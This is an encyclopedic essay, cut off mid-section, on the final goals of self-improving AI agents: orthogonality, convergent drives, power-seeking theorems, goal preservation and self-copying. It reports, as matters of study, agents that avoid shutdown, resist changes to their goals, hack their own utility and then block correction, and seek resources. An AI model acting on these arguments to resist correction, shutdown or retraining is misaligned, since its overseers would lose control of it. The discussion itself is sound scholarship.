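# Final goals of self-improving agents: intelligence, power, and shared values and concepts

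## What a final goal is, and why self-improvement raises the question

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps bring about something else. Philosophers have drawn this distinction since Aristotle. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue, adopted it to reason about machines more capable than any human. They often call a final goal a "terminal goal" or "terminal value".

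The distinction between final goals and means matters for agents that can improve or copy themselves, because such an agent needs a standard for choosing one change over another. Most alignment writers think that such an agent would value intelligence and power only as means, and that its final goal could be almost anything. Others think that intelligence, power or bare survival is the only goal that lasts. A few care mainly about whether later minds carry on the values and concepts of earlier ones. These positions are scattered across papers, blog posts and books, and their proponents have often not responded to one another directly.

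### An agent that rewrites itself

Simple agents of this kind already exist. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a single coding agent made up of a language model with fixed parameters, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each round, their system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, which yields a new agent. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on one set of tasks, SWE-bench, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another, Polyglot.

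An observer of this experiment might ask what the agent is getting smarter for. The agent is following an instruction to add a feature. The researchers want better coding agents and use test scores as their measure. The archive admits any agent that runs and can still edit code, since otherwise it could produce no further agents, and a high score makes an agent more likely to become a parent. Nothing in the experiment requires the agent to want anything for its own sake. *Terminal Value*, an AI Alignment Forum wiki entry by JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek, reserves the term "terminal value" for the top of an AI system's own hierarchy of goals, which excludes its makers' purposes. The entry adds that the concept does not usefully apply to every AI system.

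### Why the chain of reasons has to end

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health. When asked why he wants health, he says that sickness is painful. When asked why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give. Hume concludes that something must be desirable "on its own account", because a chain of reasons for wanting things cannot go on forever.

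The argument is much older than Hume. In *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, Aristotle observed that bridle-making serves riding, and that riding serves military strategy, whose end is victory. He argued that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the chain would never end and our desire would be "empty and vain". An end that we desire for its own sake, and for which we desire everything else, would be the chief good.

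Even if every chain of reasons ends somewhere, the chains may end in different places, just as every road may end in some town without all roads ending in the same town. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe accused Aristotle of wrongly inferring a single end for all the chains. *The Argument for a Final End in Nicomachean Ethics* defends him by reading the passage as practical advice that rational agents do better to organise their lives around one final end. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, defends him with logic. An end is *universal* if we pursue every end because of it, and *non-instrumental* if we pursue it because of no other end. If there is a universal end, *a*, then we pursue every other end because of *a*, so no other end can be non-instrumental. If there is also some non-instrumental end, it must therefore be *a*, and there is only one. The proof is valid, but the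 regress does not establish its premise that a universal end exists, so an agent may still have several final goals.

Vranas also found a gap in the regress argument. A chain of goals can end by looping back on itself, as when we pursue *a* because of *b*, *b* because of *c*, and *c* because of *a*. A self-improving agent could easily end up in such a circle, acquiring computing power to become more intelligent and becoming more intelligent to acquire computing power. Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe, two scholars of Aristotle, object that someone in a circle like this could get everything they desire and still get nothing they really want, because they want none of it for its own sake. Vranas replies that they may also want something in the circle for its own sake. So if a self-improving agent cares about nothing outside the circle, either it has come to want intelligence or computing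 power for its own sake, or its growth gets it nothing it really wants, and it might keep growing in either case.

Aristotle accepted that one thing can be both a means and an end. He wrote that we choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue for themselves and also for the sake of happiness. For the same reason, a proof that intelligence or power is useful for nearly any purpose would not show that nobody could want it for itself.

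### Self-improvement, self-replication and power

Self-improvement means an agent changing itself, or building a successor, to be more capable. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that an "ultraintelligent machine" could help design machines better than itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's idea concerned a feedback process in technology and does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. People, AI agents and automated tests could carry out this process together.

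Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one step of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here X is the thing that changes, such as a model or the software around it. I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, selects and applies changes, and Φ is the feedback that guides it. Self-improvement is *recursive* when the improver itself also improves. Many systems that make steady progress are not recursive, because they keep updating themselves with a fixed procedure.

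The question of final goals arises with Φ, because a change counts as an improvement only by some measure, and the formula works with any measure. The same is true of Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the theoretical design after which Zhang and colleagues named their system. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Such a proof requires some measure of benefit. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by making the mechanism that generates improvements modifiable. Its agents can in principle improve themselves at any computable task, but someone still has to choose the task.

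An agent can also extend its reach by self-replication, making further agents that are copies of it or carry on its goals. Power here means the ability to bring about many different outcomes, whichever of them one turns out to want. The extreme case is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-maker with no rivals able to threaten its control. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, also includes the case where all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept the same basic values and so in effect act as one agency.

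### The orthogonality thesis

Most alignment writers start from a claim in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." This means that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, without requiring that the ends be reasonable. Even if a fully rational being would grasp certain moral truths and act on them, an agent could lack whatever faculty this takes and still be extremely good at getting what it wants.

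The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, which Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. It is an AI system whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. It might do excellent physics or behave very politely, but only as long as doing so leads to more paperclips.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the orthogonality thesis. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work he helped to found, explains both with a story about aliens who offer a fortune for every paperclip that humans make. Humans could work out how to make a great many without special trouble, so making paperclips is a tractable problem. The weak form therefore implies that some possible agent makes paperclips because it wants them. The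 strong form adds that such an agent need not be complicated, inefficient or defective, and that it can be at least as good at making paperclips as an equally intelligent agent working for the aliens' money. Goals that are hopeless even for a paid agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, do not count against the thesis because the difficulty lies in the goal.

The strong form would be false if a paperclip maximizer had to be somewhat stupid to avoid noticing that paperclips are pointless. It would also be false if an agent had special difficulty keeping the goal of making paperclips, or designing a successor that shares it. Arbital counts such difficulties as evidence against orthogonality, and a self-improving agent has to deal with them every time it changes itself.

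Armstrong, who supports the thesis, concedes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that it is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down could hardly function at all. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also declines to argue that goals and intelligence vary freely as an agent develops, which is a large concession where self-improvement is concerned. Even if a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer is possible, it may be very unlikely that anyone will build one, or that it would still want paperclips after rewriting itself a thousand times.

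Much of the criticism concerns this gap between what is possible and what is likely or stable. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That seems right about organisms, and Bostrom had already granted that evolved aliens would probably care about things like food and injury, but he claimed that an artificial mind need not. Other critics dispute the strong form. Jessica Taylor argues that growing intelligence changes an agent's values, and Nick Land argues that the pursuit of intelligence wins out over any fixed goal.

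If final goals can be almost anything, the behaviour of intelligent agents might seem impossible to predict. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, and Bostrom both think otherwise, because certain instrumental goals help with nearly any final goal. These are the convergent drives:

- self-preservation
- goal preservation, which means keeping one's present final goals from changing
- self-improvement
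- resource acquisition

Omohundro uses the word "drives" for tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge, whereas people fill out tax returns, for example, without having a drive to do so. Tarsney groups most of these tendencies together as ways of seeking power.

A paperclip maximizer and an agent devoted to human welfare would both have reason to make themselves smarter, so watching an agent improve itself reveals very little about its final goal.

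### Psychology, prediction and ethics

The question of what self-improving agents are ultimately for can mean three things. It can be a psychological question about what a particular agent wants, a predictive question about what the agents that survive a long period of change and competition will want, or an ethical question about what later minds ought to want.

Human beings show how much the answers can differ. As JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek note, natural selection shaped human values by favouring inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the success of one's genes in spreading through oneself and one's relatives, but humans do not have inclusive genetic fitness as a goal. They want friendship, love, beauty and much else. A couple might use contraception so that they can spend their evenings playing music, because they want the music and each other's company. Other things being equal, we can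 predict that any heritable inclination to have more children will become more common than theirs. Whether they ought to have children is a separate question, and it would be odd to tell them that they should because people with different inclinations will be more numerous in a thousand years.

Writers on AI often confuse different questions about final goals. Arbital gives an example of a claim that the orthogonality thesis is meant to oppose, that whatever sort of AI one builds will end up with its own survival as its only final goal. This contradicts the thesis if it is about every possible agent, but not if it is a forecast about which agents will be left after long competition, because a paperclip maximizer could be possible and still die out. Under either reading, it remains open whether survival is worth wanting. Bostrom distinguishes what a system would do from whether its conduct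 would be rational or morally justified.

Five candidates for the final goal come up again and again:

- An arbitrary goal, such as paperclips or human welfare, which the agent happens to start with and then keeps.
- Intelligence, which the agent wants more of ahead of any fixed purpose that it might serve.
- Power, meaning control over what happens, without any particular outcome in view.
- Survival or copying, so that the agent or its pattern simply continues and spreads.
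- The continuation of shared values and concepts, so that later minds still care about and understand what earlier ones did, even if no individual agent lasts.

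## Intelligence and power as means to almost any goal

Most alignment writers would say that an agent wants intelligence, power and survival only as means to other goals, so these are unlikely to be final goals themselves. The idea is much older than AI, and one of its best-known statements is about human ambition.

### Hobbes on power

In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes attributed to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". He gave an instrumental reason for this desire. Someone who would be content with moderate power may still seek more, because nobody can be sure of keeping the means to live well without acquiring more of them. Kings, who have the most power, work to secure it through laws at home and wars abroad. Once it is secure, they start to want something else, such as fame, ease or admiration for their skill in some art.

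Hobbes also denied that there is a chief good of the kind Aristotle described. He thought happiness consists in moving from one desire to the next, so people want "to assure forever the way of [their] future desire". Someone who does not know what they will want in ten years has good reason to want money, health and influential friends now, since these will help them get most of the things they might want.

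A paperclip maximizer lacks this reason because it expects to keep wanting paperclips. It may still have to protect what it has from rivals, but a singleton would have none. An argument that nearly any agent would seek intelligence and resources must therefore also cover an agent with a fixed goal and no rivals.

### Self-improvement and resources

In a talk on his 2008 paper, Omohundro claimed that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would converge on a particular architecture through learning and self-improvement. He considered a system that has a goal and can change its own software or hardware. Some changes would ruin it, but others would make it better at reaching its goal, and each improvement helps for as long as the system runs. The system therefore has strong reason to look for improvements, and it needs a model of its own workings to tell the good changes from the ruinous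 ones. It also has reason to state its goals precisely as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, so that it can compare outcomes.

All computation and physical action take space, time, matter and energy, so acquiring more of these resources and using them efficiently both help with nearly any goal.

Bostrom agreed in 2012 that better reasoning tends to lead to better decisions, so many kinds of agents would want cognitive enhancement. But he noted that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for its own intelligence. Intelligence and knowledge also take time, storage and processing power, and an agent might have a final goal that involves not knowing certain things. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain because it no longer has much use for it.

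Not every flaw in an agent's reasoning is worth fixing. For example, a clever bookmaker can offer a series of bets that is certain to take money from anyone whose probabilities are inconsistent, but Bostrom points out that an agent that never bets has little to fear from this. He expects cognitive enhancement to be enormously valuable in the special case of an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Such an agent might get to shape the whole future according to its preferences.

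His argument about resources also depends on circumstances, especially technology. Once an agent can build a space probe that copies itself, a single successful launch is enough to colonise much of the observable universe, as long as nobody else has colonised it first. Even an agent that cares only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences, or to build computers that plan how best to use the planet. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using extra resources to check that it really has 32, if it has no better use for them. Without such technology, an agent may find that acquiring more resources is not worth the effort.

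### A choice that keeps options open

Suppose an agent comes to a fork in a path. The left path leads to outcome A. The right path leads to a room with three doors, behind which are outcomes B, C and D. The agent can go through one door and must then stay there. It knows its utility for each outcome, but an observer does not, and treats the four utilities as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Three of the four are on the right, so the right path is best with probability 3/4. If the room had 99 doors, the probability would be 99%.

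The agent can go right without wanting power for its own sake, even though the room gives it more outcomes to choose from. Suppose its favourite is C. It goes right, walks through the door to C and gives up B and D forever. It would have been just as happy with a path that led directly to C, and it would not have sacrificed anything to keep the other two doors unlocked. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would have some reason to stay in the room, if it could, with all three doors open.

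The spare doors would matter to an agent that had to choose a path before finding out what it liked. If the utilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, A is worth 1/2 on average, while the best of B, C and D is worth 3/4. The agent would give up as much as 1/4 of a unit of utility to be able to choose among B, C and D instead of taking A. Hobbes's people are in the same situation, since they want to provide for desires they do not have yet. Once the agent knows that it wants C, the other doors are worth nothing to it.

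The figure of 3/4 also depends on drawing all the utilities from the same distribution. Suppose instead that the utility of A is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, while the utilities of B, C and D are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1/2. Half the time, A is worth more than 1/2 and is the best option. The other half of the time, all four utilities fall in the same range, and A is best with probability 1/4. Overall, A is best with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, so the probability that the right path is best drops from 3/4 to 3/8, even though the room has the same number of doors.

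Counting doors can also mislead. If B, C and D are the same paperclip in three colours and the agent does not care about colour, they count as one outcome, and the two paths are equally likely to be best. If someone has trained the agent to want A, it will probably go left however many doors are on the right.

### Counting reward functions

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, proved a much more general version of this counting argument. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, sets out their model before criticising it. An agent moves around a finite set of states and gets a reward, R(s), for being in state s. A reward counts for less the later it comes, shrinking by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, with each step. V*(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent can collect from s onwards if it always makes the best possible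 moves. The power of a state is then

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where E is the average over the reward functions that the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for where the agent already is, because power should only concern what it can still bring about. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite when the agent barely discounts the future.

In the fork example, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the room has a power of 3/4 and outcome A has a power of 1/2. Outcome C also has a power of 1/2, because an agent that has gone through the door cannot go anywhere else. So an agent that wants C will go to the room and then give up a third of its power, by this measure, to reach C, and both moves are optimal.

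Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options has at least as much power for "most" reward functions. "Most" here means that if you take any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle which state gets which reward, at least as many shuffles favour the state with more options as favour the one with fewer. They also proved that moving towards more options tends to be optimal, as long as the agent cannot reach the same places by another route. In this model, shutdown is a state that leads only back to itself, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. They conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

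Thorstad accepts Turner and colleagues' theorems but objects to what people infer from them. Money would help him reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that agents would permanently disempower humanity to get power. The theorems do not establish anything about how far an agent would go.

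Thorstad also objects that the theorems leave out the people who design AI systems. Shuffling rewards at random represents complete ignorance, whereas designers choose rewards and test the results. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If a sophisticated agent would disregard the number of states in Dreamland because they are much alike, then the number of states outside shutdown is no reason to expect it to avoid shutdown either. If agents really would go to Dreamland, then designers have an easy way to make them harmless.

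I find the first possibility more plausible, for the same reason that painting a paperclip three colours does not make it three times as attractive.

Thorstad's remaining objections are to the kind of agent these models describe. The agent is clever enough to overpower humanity, yet its mind is modelled with simple tools from reinforcement learning, and it does not respond to moral reasons. An agent might be able to help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the moral values of these acts among them would favour something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a moderately decent agent to hurt her. A defender of the orthogonality thesis can reply that an agent may understand morality without caring about it. Thorstad agrees that this is possible, but he wants an argument that the agent will not care.

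An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) has the same limitation. Their agent divides resources among regions of the universe, and they prove that it will strip a region it does not care about of resources whenever this lets it gain more elsewhere. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to grinding coffee beans, which he cares little about. If designers gave the region where humans live a high enough weight, the agent would move resources into it.

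### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, if her desires were a random sample from all possible desires. He assumes that no possible world is more likely to please her than any other, and that how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes the rest. He then proves that in a one-off choice between any two acts, Sia is just as likely to prefer one as the other.

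This is consistent with the figure of 3/4 in the example of the fork, because the agent there gets to choose again once it is in the room. The advantage of the room comes entirely from being able to choose a door. If someone rolled a die to pick the door instead, an agent with random desires of Gallow's kind would be as likely to go left as right.

Gallow finds three biases in Sia's choices. She tends to favour acts that give her more choices later, and in many simple cases she tends to keep her present desires. If her desires about each world follow the same bell curve, she also tends to favour acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with many possible results is an average of their values, which tends to be middling, so a more certain act is more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst.

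He does not find a general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources. Becoming more intelligent may leave more to chance, because Sia cannot know what she will choose afterwards. A bias towards more choices also differs from a bias towards staying alive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a Sia with random desires is more likely to play, although she has a one in six chance of dying each time.

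The result is surprising partly because random desires are strange. Sia is as likely to enjoy the roulette itself as to dislike it, and she may care as much about how she reaches an outcome as about the outcome. Gallow defends this by pointing out that an agent devoted to calculating digits of pi might not want to pause its calculations to seize more matter. That is possible, but an agent that only wants the digits to exist would pause if doing so led to more digits. Gallow concludes that we need empirical work on what AI systems are likely to want, and his results show that we can predict little without it.

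Gallow also separates two claims that Bostrom ran together: that something would be useful to have, and that it is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow get many things he wants, but he is not trying to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail.

### When one position gives more power than another

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that agents would seek power by default. He compares the *lotteries* an agent can bring about from different positions. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position expands the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would accept a small enough risk of something bad to get there.

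Gaining money, energy or computing power may come close to giving an agent new options without removing any. Survival also does this, assuming that an agent could stay alive, do nothing and get whatever would have happened if it had been destroyed. But as Tarsney points out, most real choices open some possibilities and close off others, so neither alternative gives the agent all the options that the other would.

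He proves that no ranking of every position by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof works for any number of outcomes from three upwards, and four are enough to illustrate it. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please values three of the outcomes at 1 and the remaining one at 0. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0. Their expected utilities are:

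| What the position allows | Easy to please | Hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise one outcome to 1/2 | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please chooses the first position because it wants protection against the one bad outcome. The other agent chooses the second because it wants the best chance of the one good outcome. If we don't know an agent's goals, we can't say which position it is more likely to choose unless we know which sort of agent is more common.

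Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem. No agent that maximises expected utility could do better than to have it, whatever the agent wants, and near-absolute power is almost as good. So Tarsney thinks the argument is more predictive for agents with a good chance of getting near-absolute power. This is close to the case of the first superintelligence, where Bostrom expected intelligence to be most valuable. The argument is much less predictive in a world with many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they want.

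Seeking power also need not mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so meek that they would go along with any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Once people want different toppings and refuse to give way, one person's power has to come partly from reducing another's.

### How much is enough

Even if nearly all agents want some resources, they may not want a great many. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that we cannot say whether an action promotes a goal without comparing it with another action. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal compared with acquiring none. But this is alarming only if those are the agent's only two choices, and it could usually acquire a moderate amount instead.

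Sharadin rejects the alarming claim that extreme amounts of intelligence or power are better than moderate amounts for almost any goal. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now, a million dollars will help him no more than one dollar.

One possible reply is that Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so more resources always make success slightly more likely. But this works only if the agent has plenty of time and can get the resources without giving up anything it cares about. Someone who wants gum right now cannot spend years getting rich first. By contrast, a moderate amount of matter will never be enough for a goal like making as many paperclips as possible.

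It therefore matters how many agents would have such open-ended goals, and Sharadin is right that we cannot infer this from the orthogonality thesis. But an agent may have many goals at once. One that wants gum, a tidy house and as many paperclips as possible still has reason to acquire far more than the gum and the house require, unless something else it cares about gives it reason not to.

### Whether it helps to want the means for itself

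Another objection to treating power as a mere means is that an agent that wants resources for their own sake may always be better at getting them than one that is also thinking about paperclips. If so, the most capable agents would all want resources as a final goal. Nick Land goes further and holds that the convergent drives are themselves final goals.

Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* answers the objection by comparing a paperclip maximizer with an agent that only wants to hoard resources. Both have to explore space, build probes, gather materials and eventually lay rails for a cart full of titanium. The paperclip maximizer must do this without ruining its chances of making paperclips later. But the hoarder also has to lay its rails without ruining the probe, and build the probe without ruining the search for matter. Any competent agent has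 to keep its smaller plans from interfering with its larger ones. Adding one more goal at the end of the chain creates little extra work, since most of the thinking goes into problems such as how to build a probe.

Suppose that each agent's resources double every decade if it reinvests them. A tonne of steel reinvested for a century then becomes 1,024 tonnes, enough for 1,024 times as many paperclips as the original tonne would make today. A patient paperclip maximizer would therefore make hardly any paperclips for a long time and would grow almost as fast as the hoarder. Once further growth is no longer worth the wait, the paperclip maximizer turns its steel into paperclips, just as the agent in the room eventually picks a door, while the hoarder keeps its steel.

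An agent with a more complicated goal might need more computation to keep track of it. Arbital gives the example of an agent that promotes a good future for sentient beings and has to make sure that none of the computations it uses to do so are themselves sentient. Checks like this might take, say, 5% more computation, and the agent should just do them. It could build helpers that need less computation because they hoard resources for their own sake, but they would never give the resources back, so they would be worse than useless for the agent's goal.

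That is a good answer for an agent without rivals. If the agent has rivals, much depends on whether it gives up the 5% once or repeatedly. Suppose it starts level with a hoarder, is just as clever and makes no mistakes, but ends every round of growth 5% smaller than it otherwise would have. After ten rounds it has about 60% as much as the hoarder, and after a hundred rounds it has less than 1%.

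## Keeping a goal through self-modification and copying

An agent that makes itself smarter to produce more paperclips gains nothing if the smarter version no longer wants paperclips. This is why Omohundro and Bostrom both count goal preservation among the convergent drives. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die and can see that they would if he took it. He would be content with the killing afterwards, but that does not make the pill more attractive to him now.

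### The argument step by step

The argument for goal preservation has four premises:

1. The agent has a final goal that concerns the future.
2. What the agent or its successors do later will affect how well the goal is achieved.
3. They will do more for the goal if they still have it.
4. The agent foresees all this, and judges its options by the goal it has now.

The agent therefore has a reason to keep its final goal from changing, though other reasons may outweigh this one. Bostrom notes that the argument does not cover instrumental goals. For example, a paperclip maximizer that has been collecting steel should switch to aluminium as soon as it learns that aluminium works better.

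The fourth premise is the most important. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip maximizer that wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and since it has not changed its mind yet, it still judges by the number of paperclips and concludes that maximizing paperclips is the better goal.

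Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens without this premise. In one of their models, each action also sets the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. Suppose an agent will make 10 paperclips today whatever it does. It can keep its goal and make 10 more tomorrow, or it can switch to wanting cakes and bake 10 cakes tomorrow. If u₁ is its utility function today and u₂ its utility function tomorrow, it could add up the two days in two ways:

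u₁(today) + u₁(tomorrow)

u₁(today) + u₂(tomorrow)

An agent that uses the upper formula counts paperclips on both days. It gets 20 by keeping its goal and 10 by switching, so it keeps its goal. An agent that uses the lower formula gets 20 either way, and would do even better by adopting a goal that any outcome would satisfy. Everitt and colleagues describe such an agent, which earns rewards by playing chess through a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to the maximum whatever happens. After that, it only has to stop people from changing its utility back.

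An agent can also go wrong by failing to foresee the effects of changing itself. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates those effects and evaluates the future with its current utility function. An earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), showed that such an agent has at least one optimal policy that leaves its goal alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that all its optimal policies essentially do this. The agent may still speed up its own code, for example, as long as it keeps behaving in much the same way.

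These proofs apply to agents that judge the future by their present goals. Whether the AI systems people train judge the future this way is an empirical question.

### When an agent would change its goal

Bostrom allows several exceptions. If others can see what an agent wants, it may get better deals by wanting something else. For example, nobody will lend to an agent that would break its promises whenever this led to more paperclips. The agent might therefore adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let lenders check this. Others may also simply prefer it to have a different goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI system kidnaps the paperclip maximizer and orders it to care about ecosystems. The maximizer will obey if refusing would lead to fewer paperclips.

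An agent may also have goals about its own goals, such as wanting to become more compassionate. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child because they expect to love the child, even if they do not much like children now. Keeping a complicated goal also takes memory and processing power, so an agent might delete detailed provisions in its goal for a situation that will almost certainly never arise.

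Most agents probably have several goals, which makes exceptions more likely. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set, and the same is true of goal preservation. Someone who wants to raise a family but also craves gambling might happily take a pill that removed the craving.

In all these cases the agent still decides based on its current goals, so the cases are exceptions to the conclusion, not to the fourth premise. An agent may also have to restate its goal when its concepts change, which is a different problem.

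### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goal. Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night, when there is no cake to eat, she abandons this goal. By Tuesday, when a friend offers her cake and she declines, she no longer has the goal. So she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

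Southan and colleagues distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Ronya may have had a bad reason for giving up cake, but the claim that nearly all intelligent agents would preserve their goals relies only on means-rationality.

One critic in an online discussion of the paper replies that the agent makes its mistake when it decides to drop its goal. He adapts another of the paper's examples, in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The wall will not get painted unless she presses it, so pressing it is as necessary as buying the paint. If she neglects to press it, she makes that mistake while she still wants the wall to be blue.

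Southan and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They agree that it is normally irrational to make sure you will lack the means to your end, except when the missing means is the goal itself. By the time Marian fails to paint the wall, painting it is no longer her goal. The critic answers that it is irrational not to take the necessary means to your end, whether or not you later fail at something you still want.

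The critic seems to be right. If someone has to get up at six and decides not to set an alarm, the decision is irrational at bedtime, even if a noisy neighbour happens to wake them at six.

Other participants suspect that the timing problem only affects extremely short-sighted agents. An agent that counts only the paperclips from its next action has no reason to refuse a change of goal that leaves that action as productive as before. An agent that plans even two steps ahead will usually refuse, because the new goal could lead it to take a worse second step. It might accept a new goal that would lead to the same actions. Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, and is certain that killing people would never get it more paperclips. It could drop the part about killing and lose nothing by its own standards.

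Southan replies that the argument is not about short-sighted agents and does not predict what any agent will do. Southan's claim is that abandoning a goal is not irrational, even though keeping it is usually a good way to achieve it. This is a much weaker claim than it first appears, because Bostrom wanted to predict how superintelligent agents would behave. An agent that ranks its options by how many paperclips they produce will rank keeping its goal above dropping it, whether or not dropping it would be irrational.

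The remaining disagreement is about what it takes to have a goal. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and thinks a superintelligence might have goals without caring about them the way Gandhi cares about murder. One participant objects that a goal without a desire is not much of a goal, giving the example of an employee who tells the boss that their goal is to finish a report but does not want to finish it. Another participant accepts that agents with such shallow goals are possible, but does not expect people to build them by default, and knows of no satisfactory formal description of an agent that does not mind having its goals changed. Southan finds it plausible that AI systems resembling humans or today's models would protect their goals, but points out that the original argument was meant to cover radically alien minds too.

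One weakness of the pill example is that Gandhi believes murder is wrong, and a paperclip maximizer may not have a similar reason to refuse. But a pure egoist who cares only about his own pleasure would also refuse a pill that made him an altruist, even if he didn't think altruism was wrong.

### Copying as a way to spread a goal

Humans usually value their own survival for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that for software, keeping the same final goal may matter more than keeping the same body or even the same personality. A paperclip maximizer on an old server could copy itself to ten new machines and then delete the original to free up memory, without losing anything it cared about. Bostrom imagines populations of programs that swap memories and download skills so freely that they resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of separate persons. Their final values might then be a better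 way to tell them apart than their bodies or memories.

An agent can spread its goal by making copies of itself that share it. The copies can work in many places at once, and the goal survives as long as one of them does. If each of ten copies has an independent 50% chance of surviving some disaster, the chance that at least one survives is 99.9%.

This only works if the copies want the same thing as the original. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, imagines an AI, AI1, whose goal is to maximize the metal that AI1 bends. A copy with a goal of the same form wants to be the one bending the metal, so the two are rivals. Salib expects goals that refer to the agent to be the default, because training generally has to reward a system for its own actions. But a system that learned to want bent metal in general would earn the same reward as long as it was the only one bending metal,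 so it is hard to know which goal a system would learn. Even copies with a shared goal might work badly together, as the members of large organisations often do.

### Trusting a smarter successor

A successor smarter than its maker is harder to check than a copy. If an agent could predict everything its successor would do, it would already be about as clever as the successor. The agent therefore has to trust that its successor will pursue the same goals, without knowing exactly how. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this *Vingean reflection*.

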